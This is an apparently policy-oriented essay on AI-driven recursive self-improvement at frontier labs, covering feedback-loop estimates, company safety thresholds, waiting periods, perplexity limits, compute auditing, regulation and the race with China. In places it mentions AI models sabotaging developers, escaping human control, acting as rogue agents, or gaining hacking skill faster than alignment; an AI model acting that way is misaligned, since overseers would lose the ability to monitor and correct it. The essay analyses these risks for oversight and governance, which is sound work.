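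Anthropic also estimated that during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to its AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI was driving. It called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The difference between the two percentages is mildly encouraging, because alignment has to speed up more than everything else to catch up. But the estimates cover only one week, and a company could double safety's share and still direct most of AI's help to capabilities.

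### Is the loop feeding itself?

None of these measurements shows whether each improvement in AI produces enough further improvement to keep the process accelerating. METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, made outside the company, comes closer, but more chips and staff also contribute to that pace.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to isolate the feedback. They asked when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI would keep improving faster and faster even if a company added no more people or computing power. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

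Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It works as follows:

1. One more point on the index makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
2. More research makes algorithms more efficient, so that the same computing power goes further. Historically, the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research should eventually give about 15% more efficiency.
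3. More efficient algorithms raise the score. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of logarithmic growth in computing power, and better algorithms should have the same effect as more computing power. A gain of 15% is therefore worth about one point (6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1).

So if one point makes research 15% more productive, that is enough to produce the next point, and the process can sustain itself. If the productivity gain is less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

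To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll as the benefit at the end. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

A loop of this strength would still speed up progress. Each point would produce about 0.6 of another, which would produce 0.36, and so on, so a single point gained from a larger training run would eventually become 2.5 points (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5). Executives can therefore be right that AI is accelerating research even if no self-sustaining process has begun.

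However, the conclusion depends heavily on some uncertain numbers, especially two. Cunningham and colleagues treat the whole fourfold gain as a gain in research, though they note that human labor is only one input to research. One estimate they cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff account for a third of the research effort, making them four times as productive raises that effort to only about 1.6 times its earlier level (the cube root of 4), or 3% per point.

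The other number is how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of a tenfold annual improvement. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. The strength of the loop, where anything above 1 is self-sustaining, would then vary like this:

| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
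|---|---|---|
| The fourfold gain applies to all research | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| It applies only to the third that staff contribute | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The top-right figure would mean self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. That is unlikely, because the figure combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity gain that even Anthropic thinks is too high. The bottom row is more realistic. Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, so his estimate and the economists' are closer than the figures of 9% and 15% make them seem.

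These are averages over a period in which models changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

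It may also be hard to tell from outside when the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. In this model, the threshold isn't tied to a particular level of capability. Rapid progress can come entirely from sources other than self-improvement. The self-amplifying phase can also start before anyone sees progress accelerate, so a government that waited for a visible jump could act too late.

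There are also good reasons to expect an acceleration to end. Chips may become the limit, because more ideas require more experiments and some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. For example, training might have two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI nearly eliminated the computing power needed for one, the total would fall by about half and then stop falling until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

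They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI would improve quickly in areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly elsewhere. Most of the companies' impressive results are in such areas. A narrow acceleration might matter fairly little for the economy, but it would be less reassuring for human control. Because a computer break-in is also easy to verify, an AI system could become much better at hacking while its understanding of what its developers want hardly improved.

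The companies could replace much of this guesswork with data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running agents for research. As an easier step, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, adding thousands of automated researchers probably wouldn't achieve much either until the company had more chips.

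## Thresholds, waiting periods and other limits on self-improvement

Better data would also make rules on self-improvement easier to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have safety policies that require extra precautions once AI-driven research reaches a specified level. The policies are voluntary, and the companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

### Thresholds in the companies' own policies

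The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or OpenAI produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
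| Anthropic, automated research | AI fits two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Explain in a public risk report how it keeps the danger low |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI substantially speeds up AI progress | Tighten security, and argue that the model is safe before releasing it or using it widely inside Google |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stricter security |

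Most of the triggers concern speed or the amount of work AI can do, but the harms the companies want to prevent are broader. OpenAI worries that new risks, including risks to human control of the model, could appear faster than its staff can find and contain them. Under this threshold, Anthropic worries mainly that fast progress could threaten international security and upset the balance of power. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that might sabotage their developers. Google DeepMind mentions both people misusing such a model and the model acting on its own.

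A company can confirm a sustained speedup only after it has happened. If OpenAI worked at five times its 2024 pace for three months before concluding that the speedup was real, it would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The test for a superhuman research scientist could give an earlier warning, but somebody would have to decide when a model had surpassed the best human researchers.

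Anthropic's threshold is lower, and the company may be close to it. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled used the company's record from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and METR thought AI doing AI research might explain 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy uses an older baseline and the company is close enough that this difference could change the answer.

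### From thresholds to pacing

OpenAI's Critical level amounts to a very high speed limit. An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", widened the debate about slowing progress, and people disagreed about what its title meant. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compared a pause to braking a car, and took pacing to mean not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least not unless the driver could turn it off. Another commenter sympathized but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

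Eth's version is less strict than what Amodei called for in September. It would let companies keep improving their models at today's rate, whereas Amodei wanted them to slow down. By August the debate had narrowed. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the biggest question about pacing was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

### The waiting period

At the end of November, Amodei responded with a waiting period before each new model can help build the next. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that they can still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately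 starting work on its successor.

He wants Congress to require a longer initial wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could then extend it substantially. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor without shutting the reactor down.

If Congress applied the wait only to significantly better models, a company could improve its models in many small steps, none of them significant by itself. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had waited. When the wait starts also matters, because a nearly finished model may already be good at research. A wait that began only when training ended would come too late unless the law also covered unfinished versions.

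Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to become too powerful for Anthropic to stop, and generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's rule would then delay that point by 84 days (6 × 14). He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, in which case the delay would be even shorter. On the same assumptions, the legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

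But research would not stop, because people and older models would keep working. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are less than half of what the simple multiplication gives, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

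Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. During a 60-day waiting period, the company can use the old model to do research that would take 40 days with the new one, so the wait sets it back only 20 days. Over six generations, it loses 120 days rather than 360. If each new model made research three times as fast, each wait would set the company back 40 days. The waiting period therefore has the most effect when a new model is much better at research than the last, which is also when people have the most reason to want time.

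Amodei had hoped in September that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Even if the time gained grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would gain only 189 days, or about six months. An agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably to reach Amodei's goal.

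A waiting period also lets people study a model before it influences its successor, which addresses the worry about inherited flaws if they have enough time to find any. Fourteen days may be enough to run standard tests, but METR's outside review of Anthropic's February risk report came out in May, about three months later. The upper end of Amodei's legal range would give outside reviewers roughly that long, provided they could see the model from the first day.

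Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Alexander.

Gould and Bostock's result weakens the usual defense of Anthropic, which is that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 60-to-90-day wait could use up most of its lead. If older models can do most of the work during the wait, a longer wait sets a company back by much less than its full length, though this also makes the waiting period a weak limit. In the first example, a company that waited 60 days by itself would fall 20 days behind with each generation. That disadvantage would grow if rivals never waited,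 but Anthropic could probably wait more than 14 days at least once without losing most of its lead.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He said it would last at least six weeks and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

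Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found a similar, earlier statement to investors in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough to end the delay. Tech Trenches still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

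A six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep running small experiments and improving the design while they wait. The eventual model may therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. Moving people to other work probably slows capabilities progress more than the delay does. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

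The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Postponing internal deployment is more directly relevant to self-improvement than delaying a release. Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop any of them without breaking a promise.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models become, whether people or AI do the research. In November Pachocki called on developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In a passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*, he argued for basing these limits partly on perplexity because it gives a measure of general intelligence "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A company could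 not escape such a limit by claiming that people had done most of the work.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

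Small changes in the loss have accompanied large changes in ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model began to answer longstanding questions in mathematics one after another at around 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and he said OpenAI may not be testing for them.

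That uncertainty is a reason to limit the loss itself, since nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't imagined. It also makes the limit hard to choose. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki conceded several weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could achieve, and close to that floor, small reductions in loss may mean large gains in intelligence. Loss also doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz observed that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved enormously as they learned to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would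 have allowed nearly all of that progress.

A company could also cheat, for example by leaving the letter Z out of the training data. The model would predict ordinary text worse and so stay within the limit, but it would be no less dangerous. As Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an extremely capable model doesn't need the letter Z. Larsen and his coauthors at the AI Futures Project still think a perplexity limit would do some good, especially alongside other measures, though less than other pacing proposals.

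Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's (2026) *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called the loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He also wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". That statement addresses human control more clearly than the loss figures do, since they measure how well models predict, not who built them.

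The waiting period and the perplexity limit would work better together than either alone. A waiting period does not limit what the loop can produce. Reinforcement learning could still produce a much better AI researcher under a perplexity limit, but the waiting period would apply to that model.

OpenAI wanted the first limit to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but did not name a level at which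 OpenAI would stop alone if the others refused to agree.

### Public tracking and verification

OpenAI wanted to make public tracking of RSI compulsory, and such tracking could also show whether a slowdown was working. Anthropic published its own measurements in September and expected the figures to change if companies coordinated to slow down.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much companies may still withhold. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, because rivals could use a table of which methods made research faster to decide which ones to copy. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and that METR's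 findings depended on it, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

A rule on internal use is particularly hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as safety research, and therefore what its own exemption covers. Many projects fall near the boundary between the two. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and a better research assistant.

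Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen have worked out how an auditor could check a slowdown. In Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each company records every job that runs on its chips and takes four steps:

1. It logs how much chip time the job used, who started it and, for jobs that run an existing model, which model it was.
2. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and other work, counting anything that also improves capabilities as capabilities work.
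3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classed as something else.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In their example, a company spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it, and much of the rest goes to serving customers. Because the logs cover the whole company, work that moved from one model to another would still count toward the total. This would avoid the problem OpenAI found in August, when it restricted Astra and most of the freed processors went to research on other models.

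The same logs could help enforce a waiting period. An auditor could check whether any capabilities jobs used a model in the first 14 or 60 days after it finished training. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is strong enough against a company determined to cheat, but they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra checks. Their definition of capabilities work has many borderline cases, though. They recommend putting the reports where false statements carry legal penalties, such as in a company's financial disclosures.

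### Conditions for a verified pause

A pause raises the same problem of verification across national borders. According to Finance.ua's *Anthropic закликала до глобальної паузи в розвитку ШІ*, which summarizes the June report by Favaro and Clark, leading laboratories in different countries would have to agree to stop on equal terms and be able to check on one another.

Beyond fairness, Favaro and Clark gave a safety reason for these conditions. In a passage quoted in The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, they warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it merely let the least careful developers catch up. This is a good argument against stopping alone when a reckless rival is close behind, but it is weaker when the next company is about as careful as the one that stops.

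Scientific American reported that Anthropic planned to spend the months after the report discussing a coordinated slowdown with governments, researchers and rival companies. OpenAI's idea of an international organization that could arrange a slowdown would help, and so would logs like Dean and Larsen's if inspectors from other countries could trust them. Neither company has said which countries would need to join before it would stop, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic's conditions could be met or whether some country could always prevent a pause by not joining.

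### Who would control the regulator?

Amodei also wants a government agency to have the power to stop a company. Parekh explains that under this plan, the government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, which would close the gap in Amodei's June proposal. The Business Times reported that the government could temporarily halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily.

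Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded the AI video company Argil, considers this very dangerous. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expected rules for frontier laboratories to help the incumbents, which can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules themselves.

For example, an agency could abuse the power to extend a waiting period. If one company led another by three months, making only the leader wait an extra 90 days could let the other catch up. Officials might do this to favor a political ally or to punish a company that had criticized the government. They could say that the model needed more study, and secrecy about its abilities would make that claim hard to challenge.

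Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These checks mainly guard against a regulator that is too lenient. They would do little for a company that an agency had treated unfairly. That company would need protections such as published reasons, a right of appeal and a rule that extensions expire unless the agency renews them. Congress could add all of these without weakening the waiting period.

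Le Pogam's worry about incumbents is only partly convincing. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would never have to follow them. But a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would face the full burden of compliance, and the leaders would have helped design the tests.

His objection also has to be weighed against having no agency, which leaves Amodei, Altman and a few others to decide, as they do now, how much risk everyone else will bear. Voters cannot remove them. A bad regulator could misuse its power to delay, but researchers could still use an older model during the delay. A company that misjudged full RSI might do irreversible harm.

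### China and the case for a ban

An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and critics fear that it would let them take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't train on the outputs of American models or copy methods that American researchers have already proven. So if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too.

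ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or on automated AI research to reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay, about four months, would use up roughly 60% to 70% of a six-to-seven-month lead if Chinese companies did not slow down at all, and less if they slowed down even a little. The much longer wait needed to gain Amodei's year or two would be harder to defend without an agreement with China.

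ChinaTalk thinks longer delays before *release* would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer recent models to learn from. But such delays, like the pre-release tests Hassabis proposed, would not restrict internal use, so the policy that best protects the lead is the less useful one for controlling RSI.

Other critics think Amodei's plan leaves too much to the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. "Blog posts are nice," Casar wrote in answer to Amodei. "Laws are better." The ban would cover AI too powerful for people to control, whether built by people or by other AI systems.

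Unlike a waiting period, a ban doesn't depend on gaining a certain number of days. But somebody would still have to decide, before a company finished building a system, that it would be too powerful to control. That decision would require the same tests and access to internal models as Amodei's plan, and much more confidence in the results. Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made some safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times.

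## Why companies pursue what their leaders warn about

Legal limits matter more because OpenAI and Anthropic pursue what their leaders call dangerous. In his essay calling for "extreme caution", Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Anthropic made a similar case to investors in the prospectus for its share offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz described "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan and noted Anthropic's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

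Warning about a danger while adding to it isn't always hypocritical. A fisherman can want a quota and keep fishing until one is set, because his restraint alone wouldn't save the fish. Whether the same is true of AI companies depends on how good their reasons for continuing are.

### Staying at the frontier

Pachocki's reason grew out of OpenAI's history. Around 2017 the company saw its results keep improving as it used more computing power, so it sought far more than it had planned. It believed that this was the only way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He regards automated research as a more dramatic form of the same thing. Written out in full, his argument would run roughly like this:

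1. AI research will come to depend on AI systems that do research, so a company without them will fall behind.
2. A company that falls behind loses its influence over how AI turns out.
3. OpenAI's influence does enough good to justify the danger of building such systems.

The first premise is plausible, although the gains measured so far are smaller than talk of a self-improvement loop suggests. The second is weaker. Much of the recent work on automated alignment used small models that anyone can download, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that a company can still raise standards when it isn't the leader, though less powerfully. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Pachocki doesn't defend. A company that stays at the frontier by doing whatever its rivals do has little influence.

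Pachocki sets a limit on this argument, which taken alone would justify any speed. If a rival doubled its pace, OpenAI would have to double its own, and the rival could then cite OpenAI to justify its own pace. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, and that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. The limit comes from his worries about monitoring, but he didn't say how bad monitoring would have to get before OpenAI gave up its place at the frontier.

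### Stopping alone

Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory led, but would not start the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which Clark published in his newsletter, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Its signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

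How far this excuses a company depends on what it would do if it could trust the others. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and that one of them scores the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

This company would rather slow down together with its rival (worth 3 points) than win alone (2), but its worst outcome is to slow down while the rival races (0). If both race, it gets 1. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Slowing down is better whenever *q* is above one half, so the company mainly needs reassurance that its rival will slow down too. If winning alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would score one point more whatever the rival did. The company would then need a penalty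 for racing to make it slow down, however much it trusted its rival.

Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did. Its case for carrying on therefore depends on rivals being unwilling to slow down or impossible to check, but there are some signs that they are willing. Outlook Business reported that the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall called Anthropic's June proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before, because Anthropic, Hassabis and OpenAI had all moved towards stronger review of models. When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September, Altman agreed and said it had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

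Agreeing in public is easy, and Google didn't join in. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. But the more often the leaders say they would all like to slow down, the less each can blame the others' ambitions. The obstacle then becomes more a practical matter of verification and law.

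### Defense against other AI

Pachocki argues for powerful AI as a defense against the dangers he expects, including AI agents that can break into all but the most secure systems and people who deliberately train agents to do harm. In his view, powerful and aligned AI would secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He thinks there is a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to make critical systems safer.

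The argument assumes that defenders lack sufficiently capable models, but in cybersecurity that may not be their main problem. Anthropic reported that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. A smarter model would find more flaws, but the fixes would still have to reach the hospitals and power companies that run the software. Giving defenders early access to existing models and time to use them would probably help more. The case for new models is stronger when existing ones can't handle a threat, such as an attack by agents too fast for any human team to stop.

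Defense could also become an excuse for developing AI at any speed, because each company's new model is one of the dangers that the next company's model has to defend against. The argument holds only if companies use a new model for defense first. A company that trained a stronger model and immediately used it to build the next one would add to the threat faster than to the protection.

### Authoritarian states and the Race to the Top

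Amodei's main argument is geopolitical. In September he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He must be assuming that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped, that it would be worse if they built advanced AI first, and that American progress keeps them behind.

Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. A lead of that size is a reason not to stop for years, but it doesn't require maximum speed, since a country can give up part of its lead to be more careful. Amodei agrees, and wants to protect the lead in other ways, by restricting exports of advanced chips, guarding against the theft of models and stopping developers from copying models by training on their outputs. Because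 such copying is possible, American progress also helps China advance.

Who builds the system first matters a great deal if the winner can control it, because an authoritarian government could use it to dominate others. But if nobody can control it, an American laboratory's mistake could be as harmful as a Chinese one's. The argument for being first therefore supports building AI that people can control, not full RSI, which Amodei opposes anyway. It becomes weaker the closer a company comes to losing track of what it is building.

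Amodei also argues that a careful company at the front raises everyone's standards. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, and it works best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival could publish a risk report to attract researchers, but it is unlikely to give up three months of progress for the same reason.

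Amodei claims that Anthropic can reduce the total risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. That requires the improvement in standards to outweigh the acceleration he admits to causing. For instance, if Anthropic's example cut the danger by a quarter, but its work sped up the field enough to raise the danger by a third, the total risk would be about the same (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei cites the company's track record, but a record of good practices doesn't show how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

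### Sacks and Marcus

After the June report, David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticized Anthropic on X for warning that recursive self-improvement could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he added, according to Outlook Business.

Sacks's accusation of inconsistency isn't very strong. A fisherman can keep fishing while asking for a limit that binds everyone, including himself, and a company that thinks pausing alone would be useless has a reason to ask for a similar rule. Sacks has a stronger point about the size of the danger. Most people would expect someone who thought fishing might kill everyone to stop, even if others continued.

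Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted rules designed to slow its rivals. Fortune reported that the company rejects this. Amodei responded in September to the accusation, and to charges of hype and "doomerism", by saying that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

The AI researcher Gary Marcus criticized the June report for a different reason, saying that Anthropic wanted "it both ways". The Executive Brief quotes him as calling the suggested pause an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO the week before, when investors valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted this timing.

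Marcus was right in June that Anthropic's conditional promise required little of the company, because it depended on a means of verification that didn't exist. His criticism was less accurate by December, because Anthropic had delayed its next training run and adopted a short waiting period without waiting for anyone else. Freedom Bunker reported that it had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

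### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

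Coxon also explained why OpenAI and Anthropic carry on, giving a different reason for each. According to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understand the risks well but don't trust anyone else to act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. He called that an arrogant gamble for a private company to take.

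Jacob Coxon's criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he told Axios that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what would happen as the race grew tighter, because people under pressure "have to cut corners". Anthropic had recently said that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

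Coxon also thought that people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. In the table's terms, he thought companies underestimate *q*. He believed that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a pace, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Forlini (2026), writing in *Fortune*, complained that he did not say what anyone should do. That is a little harsh, though he left others to work out how the ban would operate.

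His testimony deserves some weight because he gave up money to give it. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* adds that he still held OpenAI stock, but his post accused OpenAI of recklessness, which was unlikely to raise its share price. The larger limitation is that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and named none of the executives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct".

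### Sincerity, marketing or regulation

Critics and defenders offer three explanations for the warnings. The leaders may be sincerely worried but trapped by competition. They may be advertising, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and a company that frets about it sounds trustworthy. Or they may want regulation that suits them. The three would lead to somewhat different behavior:

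| | Sincere worry under competition | Marketing | Bid for favorable regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly action | Gives up some revenue or lead, and more if rivals do too | Gives up little that customers or investors would miss | Accepts rules that hurt rivals more |
| Timing | Warns when evidence of danger appears | Warns around launches and share sales | Warns when lawmakers are deciding |
| Openness | Publishes unflattering findings and admits outside evaluators | Publishes impressive findings | Publishes what supports its preferred rules |

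Much of what the companies did in 2026 fits all three motives. Any of them could explain an essay about the enormous power of AI, a request for legislation or a refusal to stop unless other companies do too.

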